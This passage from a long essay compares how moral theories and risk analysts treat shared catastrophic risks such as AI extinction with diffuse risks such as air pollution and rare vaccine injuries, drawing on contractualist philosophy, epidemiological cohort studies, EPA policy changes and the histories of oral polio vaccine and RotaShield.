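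The discounted view gives its oddest results when AI could also save lives. If a system is certain to find a cure for one dying patient but has a 5% chance of causing extinction, the patient has an almost full complaint against shelving it, while everyone else has only one-twentieth of a full complaint against releasing it. A contractualist who compares people's complaints strictly one at a time must release the system, even though the expected number of deaths is 400 million.

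### Whether small complaints can ever add up

Some opponents of aggregation allow a little of it. They think many smaller complaints can outweigh a larger one if the smaller complaints are "relevant", meaning strong enough compared with the larger one. Saving ten people from quadriplegia may take priority over saving one person from death, but saving people from headaches may not, no matter how many people have them. Curran draws on a test of relevance from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, under which a harm is relevant to a stranger's death only if we would be permitted to let the stranger die to avoid suffering that harm ourselves.

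She applies the test to Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. Crossing would give him a very small risk of being hit by a car, but most people would say he must cross anyway. Tiny risks of death therefore fail the test, just as headaches do, and the 100 million citizens' complaints do not count against the patients'.

At a risk of 5%, the test seems to give the opposite answer. If Harry had one chance in twenty of dying on the road, few people would think he had to cross. Complaints of that size could count against a certain death, and eight billion of them would easily outweigh the dying patient's complaint. But this reasoning applies only to those who can remove most of a large risk. Curran points out that a complaint depends on how much someone can reduce the risk, however high it was at first, so a donor who takes one ten-millionth off a 5% risk is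 in no better position than Arthur.

The order of the steps also matters. Arthur could first ask which harms are relevant to each other and discount for probability afterwards. Death is relevant to death, so he could add up the 100 million complaints, and 100 million × 0.0000005 is 50, which is more than ten. Curran rejects this order because of what it implies in other cases. Suppose a new flight path would greatly shorten many journeys but would give the only inhabitant of a remote island a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. Delays are not relevant to death, so if we compare the harms before discounting, the islander's complaint rules out the flights however small the risk is.

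That result would be welcome if the risk were extinction and the benefit mere convenience. But the rule that produces it would also forbid ordinary road traffic, as would a contractualism that never discounts harms for their probability. Endörfer proposes counting a harm only when each of n people has at least about a 1-in-n chance of suffering it, but this does not work for shared risks. With eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is far above the threshold, even though almost certainly nobody will be harmed.

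Curran admits that her conclusion looks like an argument against contractualism. Her example is a city of 10 million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. The government can either make the city safe or pay to treat Donald, a man who lives far away and will otherwise die. Contractualists of both kinds seem to have to save Donald, although making the city safe would save 5,000 lives in expectation.

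She suggests that governments should justify whole programmes of disaster prevention instead of each project separately. Eruptions, floods and earthquakes keep happening, so a country that protects itself against all of them can be confident of saving somebody eventually, and can cite those people's complaints when it justifies the programme to Donald. This works well for natural disasters but less well for extinction, which can happen only once. Even a programme that removed a 5% risk would have a 95% chance of saving nobody. Contractualists could more easily justify rules against AI accidents that kill thousands, and those rules might also make extinction less likely.

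Curran ends undecided. She still thinks we must stop a train to save a man on the track, however many passengers will be late, and that we may spend money to prevent catastrophes, but she suspects no moral theory can consistently allow both.

### Malaria nets or the prevention of extinction

Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, writing for Rethink Priorities, reach similar conclusions from the ex ante view alone. They ask whether a contractualist should give money to a charity that distributes malaria bed nets or to work that slightly reduces the risk of extinction. In their example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or all the others' risks. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average and helping Amy would save half a life, but Fischer and his co-author think a contractualist should probably help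 Amy because no one else has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

They then argue that bed nets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction reduces anyone's. They say such work might commonly lower the risk by one part in 10,000. Counting future generations does not strengthen the case for extinction work, they argue, because any particular future person has almost no chance of being born, given the number of sperm and eggs that each couple produces, and so has almost no complaint.

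For people who are willing to add up harms across individuals, future generations matter enormously. Curran reports an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, which they regard as very conservative, that the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million future lives as well as 8,000 present ones.

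Fischer and his co-author concede that preventing extinction from AI "clearly beats" fighting poverty, even for a contractualist, if the probability of extinction is high enough and people can reduce it by enough. They add that the danger must threaten people who are already alive, that experts disagree enormously about its size, and that most people probably shouldn't accept figures high enough to put preventing extinction first.

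The strength of each person's complaint depends on how much a measure would reduce their risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a net lowers a child's risk of death by one in 1,000. If a research project lowers everyone's risk from AI by one in 10,000, each person's complaint against cancelling it is a tenth as strong as the child's complaint against going without a net. If a law cuts everyone's risk from 5% to 4%, each person's complaint against repealing it is ten times as strong as the child's. A contractualist could therefore advise an individual donor to buy nets and a government to regulate AI.

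### Reducing a risk and imposing one

Arthur and people who donate bed nets are deciding whom to help. Arthur did not put the 100 million people in danger, and the donors did not cause malaria. An AI company that releases a dangerous system creates the risk itself, and most people think creating a risk needs a stronger justification than failing to help. For example, a factory owner who poisons a river cannot excuse it by giving the money he saved to a hospital.

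The complaint against creating a risk can also be much larger than the complaint against failing to reduce one. A donor can usually remove only a small part of an existing danger, but the people a company endangers can complain about all the danger it adds. The company may reply that a rival would soon release the same system, so holding back would hardly change anyone's prospects. This reply is strong if we judge the company's decision in isolation, but Scanlon asks us to judge principles, which apply to everyone in the same position. If the alternative to letting every company take the risk is letting none take it, each person can complain about the full 5%.

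An absolute duty not to kill has to allow small risks, or it would forbid driving. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes multiplying the probability of killing by the number of people who would die, then rounding the result to the nearest step on a scale that depends on the context. Barrington intends the rule for AI systems trained to obey absolute duties, but people could follow it too. The expected number of killings from a drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, so the drive's benefits can justify it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected killings, which does not round to zero. Barrington prefers this rule to ignoring small probabilities, which would treat a small risk of killing a billion people as no worse than the same risk of killing one.

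He also notices that someone could get round the rule by splitting one killing into many acts, each with a negligible risk, so he suggests rounding more finely for those who have already taken some risk. Finer rounding could be needed for a company that releases one AI model after another. But the rule adds up deaths across people, which contractualists refuse to do, so it cannot distinguish between diffuse and shared risks. Counted this way, a vaccine programme that will kill ten people involves ten expected killings, and an absolute duty not to kill might forbid it.

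Aaron James, who defends the ex ante view, thinks that some risks are hard to justify because of the system that produces them. His examples in *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2015) are the collapse of financial markets and ecological disaster. He argues that imposing such a risk can be unjust even if nobody is ever harmed and no particular person is to blame, because people have failed in a shared responsibility he calls "Collective Due Care". He thinks this responsibility rules out deciding purely by adding up costs and benefits and requires a kind of precaution.

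*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) explains why ordinary rules of conduct fail for systemic risks. These risks come from many connected actions, each of which is not wrong in itself and contributes negligibly to the danger, so a rule that tells individuals to avoid causing harm does little to reduce it. In James's view, people must act together to take whatever reasonable precautions are available, until everyone who bears the risk has favourable expectations.

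This describes traffic and polluted air at least as well as it describes AI. Millions of drivers and chimneys each add very little risk, whereas a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems and each may add a good deal. If one of those companies caused a catastrophe, any survivors would know whom to blame. James therefore gives a reason for precaution about all three that does not depend on whether people would die together.

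### One death for certain, or two deaths or none

Economists and decision analysts compare possible death tolls directly. They have to choose between different ideas of fairness and safety even when only two people, Ann and Ben, are at risk. All four arrangements below have one expected death.

| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die | Individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies | 0 | 1 | 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0 |
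| A coin decides which of them dies | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ each |
| Each tosses a separate coin for life or death | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | ½ each |
| One coin decides for both | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ each |

Someone who wants equal chances beforehand will object only to condemning Ann. Someone who wants people to end up equally well off will prefer one coin for both, because only then must they live or die together. This preference for a common fate is a form of ex post egalitarianism, associated with the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosophers Alex Voorhoeve and Luc Bovens. Someone who wants above all to avoid both deaths will reject the common coin and may not care whether Ann is condemned or a coin decides who dies.

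Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, borrow a more realistic example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a 25% chance of dying whatever they choose. If they take separate planes, exactly one dies and the other three grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that they all live and a 25% chance that they all die, leaving nobody to grieve. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together.

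The President and Vice President of the United States, by contrast, travel separately. If each flight has a probability p of crashing, flying together gives a probability p that both die. Flying separately reduces this to p², but raises the probability that at least one of them dies from p to 2p − p². They fly separately despite this because the country needs somebody to take over.

Human extinction resembles both cases. It would leave nobody to mourn, which counts in favour of a common fate, but also nobody to carry on, which counts against it. An ex post egalitarian who considered only the first point would have to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to 8,000 separate deaths, because extinction leaves no inequality between the living and the dead. A sensible egalitarian also cares about how well people's lives go and whether anyone is alive, and so would not prefer the risk of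 extinction on grounds of equality alone.

### Equal risks and catastrophes

In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) considered projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the risk while a different group benefits. In *Equity and Public Risk*, also from 1980, he concluded that if a planner prefers a more equal distribution of individual risks and judges outcomes by the number of deaths, the planner must be willing to gamble with that number, and so cannot also be averse to catastrophes.

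The case of two people shows why. Let Ann's risk be p and Ben's q, and let the two risks be independent.

1. The probability that both die is pq, and the probability that neither dies is 1 − p − q + pq.
2. Making the risks more equal while keeping p + q the same leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged but increases pq. If the risks change from 80% and 20% to 50% and 50%, pq rises from 16% to 25%.
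3. The probability that both die and the probability that neither dies therefore rise by the same amount, here 9 percentage points, and the probability of exactly one death falls by twice as much.
4. A planner who welcomes the change must prefer an even chance of two deaths or none to one certain death.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) restate Keeney's point for larger populations as a choice between the certain death of one unidentified person out of N and an independent 1/N risk of death for each of the N people. Keeney's egalitarian planner prefers the independent risks, but a planner who is averse to catastrophes prefers the certain death, as did most of the people Hammerton and colleagues questioned.

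A planner who follows Keeney's reasoning to its conclusion would also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to 8,000 certain deaths. Equality doesn't justify this preference, since everyone's risk is one in a million in both cases. The preference comes from considering only the number of deaths. By that standard, condemning Ann is the same as tossing a coin to decide whether she or Ben dies, because exactly one person dies either way. A planner who also considers each person's risk can choose the coin toss, which treats the two equally and still prevents both from dying.

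Later work took such distinctions into account. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, separated the fairness of the process from the fairness of the resulting deaths. *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, a technical note from the same year, developed measures of both kinds of equality, which planners could combine with the number of deaths to rank their options. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, examined which principles for comparing death tolls are compatible with one another. None of this work reconciles ex post equality with avoiding catastrophes, because two people at risk share the same fate only if both may die together.

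Fairness conflicts with avoiding catastrophe when many people may die from one cause. The conflict matters little in practice for diffuse risks, because in a large population the death toll is almost fixed even when everyone's risk is equal.

### How much worse it is to lose everyone at once

Rheinberger and Treich compare two risks with the same expected number of deaths and call one more catastrophic if its possible death tolls are more spread out. Formally, D is more catastrophic than D′ if the expected value of f(D) is no higher than that of f(D′) for every concave function f (one whose graph never bends upwards). A planner is catastrophe averse if they prefer the less spread-out risk, catastrophe accepting if they prefer the more spread-out one, and neutral if they are indifferent. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths for a catastrophe, and it takes account of the second-worst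 and third-worst outcomes as well as the worst.

The strength of the aversion can matter a great deal. Suppose the badness of d deaths is d raised to some power. With a power of 1, a planner is neutral and counts only expected deaths. With a power of 2, a planner considers a one-in-a-million chance of extinction a million times as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. With a power of ½, which makes each further death matter less, a planner considers that chance one-thousandth as bad as the 8,000 deaths.

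These disagreements shrink as the probability rises. A 5% chance of extinction has the same expected toll as 400 million certain deaths. One planner would now rate the risk 20 times as bad as those deaths, and the other about 22% as bad. The assessment of a one-in-a-million risk depends almost entirely on which planner is right, but at 5% it hardly matters, because 400 million deaths would already be worse than any war in history.

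Moral argument has not settled which power to use. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three problems, each with 200 expected deaths. One is certain to kill 200 people, one has a 50% chance of killing 400, and one has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. He would prioritize the third, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people. That is plausible, since the survivors would also lose much of what they depend on. Extinction would leave no survivors, so a similar argument about AI would have to rest on the loss of future generations or of everything that people have built.

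In economic models, such judgements can make a large difference to the recommended policy. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, tried a different mathematical form for society's preferences in a model of catastrophic climate change. In their illustration, this changed the recommended policy about as much as multiplying the probability of catastrophe by 100 would.

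## Population studies: who dies from air pollution and who gains

An ex ante contractualist judging air pollution needs to know how large each person's risk is, and an ex post contractualist needs to know how much the eventual victims lose. Death certificates don't record either, so researchers infer the deaths from pollution by comparing large groups of people who breathe different air.

### From death rates to deaths

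Most of the harm from outdoor air pollution comes from fine particles called PM2.5, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. Their concentration is their weight in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

In one of the largest cohort studies, Di, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population*, followed 61 million Americans from 2000 to 2012, of whom 22.6 million died. All were at least 65 and belonged to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The researchers worked in three steps:

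1. They estimated what each person breathed. A neural network combined readings from almost 2,000 monitoring stations with satellite and weather data to predict the particle level in every square kilometre of the country, and each person received the yearly average for their postal district.
2. They compared the death rates of people of the same sex, race and age group in cleaner and dirtier districts, adjusting for local poverty, education, smoking and other differences.
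3. They fitted a curve linking the particle level to the death rate. The rate rose by 7.3% for every extra 10 micrograms, and they saw no sign of a safe level down to 5 micrograms.

Other researchers use such a curve to calculate a death toll. Suppose that 1,073 older people die in a town in one year and that, according to the curve, only 1,000 would have died if the air had held 10 micrograms less. A statistician attributes the other 73 deaths, 6.8% of the total, to the particles, though nobody can tell which of the 1,073 deaths they were.

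There may not have been exactly 73 victims, because everyone dies once and pollution can only bring deaths forward. Adult death rates double with roughly every eight years of age, so a 7.3% higher rate is like being about ten months older. People who lived with that higher rate throughout adulthood would on average die nearly ten months early. Perhaps everyone loses those ten months, or perhaps one person in 15 loses 12 years and the rest lose nothing. We can't tell which from death rates alone, but the difference matters to an ex post contractualist, who would see a modest complaint from everyone in the first case and a grave complaint from a few people in the second.

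People in more polluted districts may also die younger for reasons other than pollution, and Medicare's records don't include smoking, weight or income. Di and colleagues checked a survey of 57,154 Medicare members that does include them, and concluded that smoking and income were unlikely to have distorted the result. But when the effect is only a few per cent, a fairly small hidden difference could still distort the estimate.

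### Using the wind as an experiment

Deryugina, Heutel and colleagues (2019), in *The Mortality and Medical Costs of Air Pollution*, used changes in wind direction to get around the problem. In Boston, particle levels are highest when the wind blows from the direction of New York and lowest when it blows from the ocean. Wind direction does not change who smokes or who is poor, so the team could compare older people in the same county on days with different winds, adjusting for temperature, rain and wind speed.

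An extra microgram for a single day caused 0.69 additional deaths per million older people over three days. Emergency hospital admissions also rose, while planned admissions did not, as expected if the particles were making people suddenly ill. The number of extra deaths kept growing over 28 days, so the victims were not just people who would have died within the month anyway.

If one extra microgram did the same harm every day, it would cause about 250 deaths a year per million older people. The curve from Di and colleagues gives about 350. These results are similar in size even though the methods are very different, but the comparison is crude because years of exposure may do damage that a single bad day does not.

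Deryugina and colleagues also estimated how much life the victims lost. The typical Medicare member had 11 years left to live. Adjusting for the victims' age and sex reduced the estimated loss by a third, and adjusting for their medical history reduced it by another 40%. The final estimate was 2.99 years of life lost per million people for each extra microgram, or a little over four years per death. This could still be too high if the victims were frailer than their records showed. The estimate covers only short-term exposure, so it doesn't show how much life people lose by breathing dirty air for decades.

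A day's extra pollution had almost no effect on the death rate of about three-quarters of older people and a large effect on about 5%. The most vulnerable 1% were on average seven years older than the least vulnerable three-quarters, and the share with dementia was 38 percentage points higher. Some people's risk is therefore much greater than the average, and doctors could often recognise them.

### Disagreement about cleaner air

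Researchers disagree more about places where the air is already fairly clean. Boogaard, Crouse and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels*, reviewed three large projects funded by the Health Effects Institute. In an enlarged Medicare cohort of 68.5 million people, five statistical methods all gave a 3% to 4% increase in the death rate per 5 micrograms, close to what Di and colleagues had found. In Europe the estimates ranged from about 2% in the Netherlands to 14% in Denmark. In Canada the increase was 4%, but it disappeared when the analysis included only the roughly 70% of people exposed to less than 10 micrograms.

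Other results also count against a simple curve. *Particulate Matter Exposures, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Disease* reports no link between particles and the overall death rate among male health professionals in the northeastern and midwestern United States. These men had similar occupations, which removes one source of bias, but the group was far smaller than Medicare's, so the study could more easily have missed an increase of a few per cent. Hess and Chan (2025), in *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort*, examined the tenth of Medicare members with the cleanest air and found higher mortality from particles only among Native Americans.

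Studies of changes over time mostly suggest that the effect is real, and possibly larger than usually estimated. *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults* compares American counties where coal plants closed with counties where none did, before and after the closures. Closures lowered the particle level by about 2 micrograms per cubic metre and deaths by 3.6%, mainly among people over 75. This fall in deaths is more than twice what the main curve of Di and colleagues would predict. The evidence that particles kill is strong, but the number of deaths at low levels could be well above or below the usual estimates.

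### The whole practice and a single power station

The Health Effects Institute counted 7.9 million deaths from polluted air worldwide in 2023, an average individual risk of about 1 in 1,000. India and China each had more than two million of these deaths, which puts the average risk in each country above 1 in 750. For the United States, *Inequity in consumption of goods and services adds to racial–ethnic disparities* (Tessum, Apte and colleagues, 2019) estimates 131,000 deaths from fine particles in 2015, or about 1 in 2,400 people, and mentions other estimates from 93,000 to 213,000. Even the lowest estimate would make the yearly risk almost 300 times as large as one in a million.

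*Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023) attributes 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to 480 coal-fired generating units. Ten of these units account for more than 5,000 deaths each. The researchers modelled how the wind carried the units' sulphur dioxide, which turns into fine particles, and used Medicare records to estimate how the death rate rose with exposure to these particles.

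Medicare had about 36 million older members in an average year of their data, which gives the following approximate risks.

| Source of pollution | Deaths a year among older Americans | Average individual risk for the year |
|---|---|---|
| All coal units, 1999–2007 | 43,000 | 1 in 840 |
| Keystone plant in Pennsylvania, before 2008 | 640 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Keystone after it installed scrubbers | 80 | 1 in 450,000 |
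| Average coal unit, 1999–2020 | 44 | 1 in 800,000 |

The risk from coal looks larger than the national risk from all particles because the coal figure covers only older people, who die at much higher rates, and because coal pollution was much worse before 2008. People downwind of Keystone faced a higher risk than average, and people in California faced a much lower one. Still, hardly anyone faced a large risk from this one plant, although it brought forward hundreds of deaths a year.

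Estimates of deaths from coal pollution depend heavily on how harmful coal particles are. Henneman and colleagues found them about twice as dangerous as fine particles in general. With standard risk curves for all fine particles, they would have attributed 200,000 to 240,000 deaths to coal. When they adjusted their exposure estimates to match measured sulphates, they got 790,000. They acknowledge that the total can't be checked directly. An unmeasured factor could explain the result if it raised both the death rate and coal exposure by about 12.5%, but death rates fell faster where coal pollution fell faster, which makes such a factor less likely.

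A single car journey adds almost nothing to anyone's risk. Tessum and colleagues attribute 83,000 of the deaths in 2015 to what Americans bought and used, including fuel. Divided among 320 million people, that is about 1/3,900 of an expected death per person for the year. Even if a person's entire share came from 1,000 car journeys, each journey would cause about one four-millionth of an expected death, spread over the whole country. Over 80 years at the same rate, however, one person's consumption would cause about a fiftieth of an expected death.

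### Who causes the pollution and who breathes it

People who object to air pollution often say it benefits one group and kills another. Tessum and colleagues tested this by tracing emissions to the purchases that caused them. If a factory uses electricity to make fertiliser, for example, the power station's smoke counts towards the food people buy that was grown with it. They compared the particle level each group breathed with the level its consumption caused for the population as a whole, adjusted for the size of the group.

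| Group in the United States | Breathes (micrograms) | Causes (micrograms) | Excess of breathing over causing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.0 | 3.8 | 56% |
| Hispanic | 5.5 | 3.4 | 63% |
| White and all others | 4.6 | 5.5 | −17% |

Black and Hispanic Americans breathe much more pollution than they cause, mostly because they consume less than other Americans and only partly because they live in more polluted places. Deaths are probably distributed even more unequally than exposure, because Di and colleagues found that the same increase in particles raised the death rate of Black people three times as much as that of the whole cohort. Foreign buyers of American goods accounted for another 11,000 deaths but breathed hardly any of the pollution.

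But every group also causes a good deal of pollution. Black Americans' consumption, which includes electricity, food and transport, causes almost two-thirds as much pollution as they breathe. People therefore exchange part of the risk, as drivers do, and some people impose the rest on others. These averages don't measure how much any one person gains, and spending is a poor guide to that, because a poor family may value its first few hours of heating more than a rich family values its heated swimming pool.

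Electricity can be generated with less pollution, so pollution shouldn't be credited with all of electricity's benefits. After Keystone installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke, its estimated toll fell by 560 deaths a year. The extra pollution had saved its customers only the cost of the scrubbers. Across the country, the exposure caused by personal consumption halved between 2003 and 2015 while consumption grew. The fact that people living downwind also use electricity is therefore not enough to justify exposing them to the risk.

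### Industries whose damage exceeds their value added

Economists can ask whether an industry's gains outweigh the harm, whoever bears it. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) started with American emissions in 2002 and used a computer model to calculate the damage across the country from one more ton of a pollutant at one source. They repeated this for about 10,000 sources and six pollutants. They then multiplied the damage per ton by the tons emitted to get each industry's total damage, and compared this with the industry's value added, which is the value of its output minus what it buys from other businesses.

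In seven industries the damage was greater:

- coal-fired power stations;
- oil-fired power stations;
- solid waste incineration;
- sewage treatment;
- stone quarrying;
- marinas;
- manufacturing of petroleum and coal products.

Coal power did the most total damage, between 0.8 and 5.6 times its value added. The range is wide because the estimate depends on the value placed on a risk of death, whether that value falls with age, and the curve linking particles to mortality.

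A high ratio of damage to value added is better evidence that an industry should pollute less than that the country would be better off without it, because the owners bear so little of the cost of each ton they emit. Value added is measured at market prices, so it leaves out whatever customers would have paid above the price, which for electricity is a great deal. For sewage plants, the calculation includes the damage they do to the air but not the good they do to the water.

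The value of reducing pollution depends heavily on how many years of life its victims lose. At $5 million per statistical death, preventing 560 deaths a year, as Keystone's scrubbers did, is worth $2.8 billion a year. Deryugina and colleagues instead value each year of life at $100,000. If each victim lost about four years and four months, as in their study of short-term exposure, preventing the same 560 deaths would be worth about $240 million.

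### How regulators count the deaths

Regulators respond to this evidence mainly by limiting average particle levels. Boogaard and colleagues report that the World Health Organization recommended in 2021 that yearly averages stay below 5 micrograms, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered its limit from 12 to 9 in 2024. According to Newsday, the EPA under President Biden estimated that its proposal for tighter particle limits would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

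In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It made the change in a rule that weakened pollution limits for power plant turbines burning fossil fuels, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) cites an internal email that extends the change to all proposals from the agency's air office.

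The EPA disputes that headline. A spokesperson told Axios that not monetizing health effects is not the same as ignoring them (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026), and the agency says it will resume monetizing them once its models meet "rigorous" standards. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. But according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments*, the turbine rule contains no analysis of health benefits, in dollars or otherwise.

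The agency's stated reason is that its earlier figures gave a false sense of precision, especially now that the air is cleaner. It has a point about low particle levels, where the Canadian and American results conflict. But the usual remedy for false precision is to publish a range, and a range for the turbine rule could have included zero benefit. If an official lists a rule's costs in dollars but leaves the entry for lives saved blank, anyone who subtracts the costs from the benefits will value those lives at zero, which is also a precise figure and has very little evidence behind it.

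## Trials and safety monitoring: vaccines that protect most recipients and harm a few

Serious injuries from vaccines are so rare that a health service may give millions of doses before anyone notices them. Regulators therefore have to approve a vaccine before they know all its dangers, and they have sometimes changed their minds after learning more.

### Why large trials miss rare harms

Suppose a vaccine seriously injures one recipient in 100,000, and its maker tests it on 40,000 people, half of whom get a placebo. The expected number of injuries among the 20,000 vaccinated people is 0.2, and there is an 82% chance that none will occur. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the maker would have to vaccinate about 300,000 people. A single case would still be weak evidence that the vaccine was responsible, because most of the illnesses that vaccines cause also occur in unvaccinated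 people.

Some vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children, slightly raise the risk of intussusception, in which one part of an infant's bowel slides into the next and blocks it. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* explains that the makers of the two main vaccines each ran a trial of more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk of between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000. Neither trial found a difference in intussusception risk between vaccine and placebo. According to *Childhood Intussusception*, later studies in some richer countries found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants. If half the infants in each trial received the vaccine, a risk that small would have added less than one case per trial.

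Monitoring after approval can find such harms because far more people take the vaccine. It usually goes in stages:

1. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report illnesses that follow a dose to a central register, such as the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in the United States.
2. Officials compare the number of reports with the number they would expect by coincidence. If a disease strikes one infant in 2,000 during the first year of life, about ten in a million will fall ill in the week after a dose even if the vaccine is harmless.
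3. If there are too many reports, researchers compare children who had the illness with similar children who didn't, and check whether more of the sick ones had recently had the vaccine.
4. They estimate the number of extra cases per million doses, and regulators weigh these against the disease.

Reports alone are a poor measure of risk, because doctors miss many cases and publicity can prompt many reports of illnesses the vaccine didn't cause. Timing helps identify real reactions, which tend to cluster in a few particular days after a dose, while coincidental illnesses should be spread fairly evenly over the following weeks.

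### The break-even test for one dose

Whether a rare injury makes a vaccine a bad choice depends on the disease. Leave other people aside for the moment and count only deaths. Let d be a person's risk of dying from the disease while the vaccine would protect them, e the vaccine's efficacy (the share of such deaths it prevents), and r the risk that the dose itself kills. An unvaccinated person's risk is d. A vaccinated person's risk is r + d(1 − e), because the vaccine sometimes fails. The dose is therefore in the person's interest if

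r < d × e.

If a disease would kill 1 person in 10,000 and a vaccine is 90% effective, the vaccine prevents more deaths than it causes as long as it kills fewer than 9 recipients in 100,000. A vaccine that kills one recipient in a million has one-ninetieth of that break-even risk. Among 10 million people, the disease would kill 1,000 if nobody were vaccinated. If everyone were vaccinated, 110 would die, 100 from the disease and ten from the vaccine.

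The less effective a vaccine is, the smaller the risk it can justify. *On the Concept and Ethics of Vaccination for the Sake of Others* (Kraaijeveld, 2023) reports that flu vaccines were only 41% effective on average over 14 seasons. If they also cut the risk of death by 41%, someone with a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from flu this winter should refuse a dose that carries a risk of death above about four in a million.

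The risk from the disease includes the chance of catching it, so the same dose can pass the test during an epidemic and fail it afterwards. If a safer vaccine exists, passing the test is not enough, because the vaccine should then be compared with the safer one.

### Oral polio vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened viruses. Very rarely, one of them mutates in the gut, enters the nervous system and paralyses the recipient or a close contact. *Advances and challenges in poliomyelitis vaccines* estimates that there are 4.7 such cases per million births worldwide (range 2.4 to 9.7), or about 500 a year.

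Wild polio paralyses between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 of the susceptible people it infects, depending on the type of virus, according to *A Health Economic Analysis for Oral Poliovirus Vaccine to Prevent COVID‐19*. If the vaccine protected perfectly, it would reduce a child's risk of paralysis whenever the chance of infection was above about 1 in 1,000 for the most dangerous type, or 1 in 100 for the mildest. The vaccine is at least a hundred times safer than going without it where nearly every unprotected child catches polio, but more dangerous than going without it where polio has disappeared.

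*Vaccine chronicle in Japan* describes a polio outbreak in 1960 with about 5,800 cases of paralysis. The next year the Japanese government imported the oral vaccine while a trial was still under way, and health workers gave 15 million doses within a month. After 1980, doctors found no wild virus in patients with suspected polio. All the remaining paralytic cases came from the vaccine, at a rate of about one in 1.4 million recipients. Yet Japan kept using it until September 2012, partly because plans for a domestic replacement had stalled.

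The inactivated vaccine that replaced the oral one is made from killed virus and cannot cause polio. In *Stanley Plotkin, MD, Discusses Scientific Progress and the Complexities of Public Health*, the vaccine scientist says that more than ten vaccine-caused cases a year became unacceptable in the United States once wild polio had gone. The country completed its switch in 2000. The oral vaccine was no more dangerous than before, but children were now very unlikely to be exposed to the disease it protected them from.

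Poorer countries had reasons to keep using the oral polio vaccine. *Immunization Against Poliomyelitis and the Challenges to Worldwide Poliomyelitis Eradication* mentions that it is inexpensive, easy to give, and produces immunity in the gut, and that the vaccine virus spreads to unvaccinated people and protects them too. But the virus also paralyses some of these people, who never agreed to take the vaccine.

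A compromise was to use both vaccines. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine and Impact on Vaccine-Associated Paralytic Poliomyelitis* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised countries using the oral vaccine to add at least one inactivated dose. International plans also called for removing the type 2 virus from the oral vaccine in 2016. That virus accounted for about 40% of vaccine-caused paralysis, although wild type 2 polio had been extinct since 1999.

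People born with immune deficiencies also face a far higher risk from the vaccine than the average recipient. *Vaccine-associated Paralytic Poliomyelitis in Immunodeficient Children, Iran, 1995–2008* puts their risk at more than 3,000 times the usual one. If the usual risk is one in a million births, theirs is about 1 in 300, which is similar to an ordinary child's risk of paralysis after catching polio. The paper recommends screening newborns. Frick's view that officials must spend a reasonable amount on identifying vulnerable people would support this where a country can afford it.

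### RotaShield

RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, received American approval on 31 August 1998. In trials it had prevented 70% to 90% of severe cases. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a few vaccinated infants had also developed intussusception, too few to be statistically significant. The maker listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and officials set up a search for it in VAERS.

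By July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports, and the authorities suspended the vaccine. A national study then confirmed the danger. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* puts the risk at about 1 in 10,000 recipients (range 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000) and reports that infants were more than 30 times as likely as usual to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose. The maker withdrew RotaShield on 15 October. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports 101 confirmed cases by then. Vaccination had stopped in July, so most of the extra cases were presumably older ones that had gone unreported.

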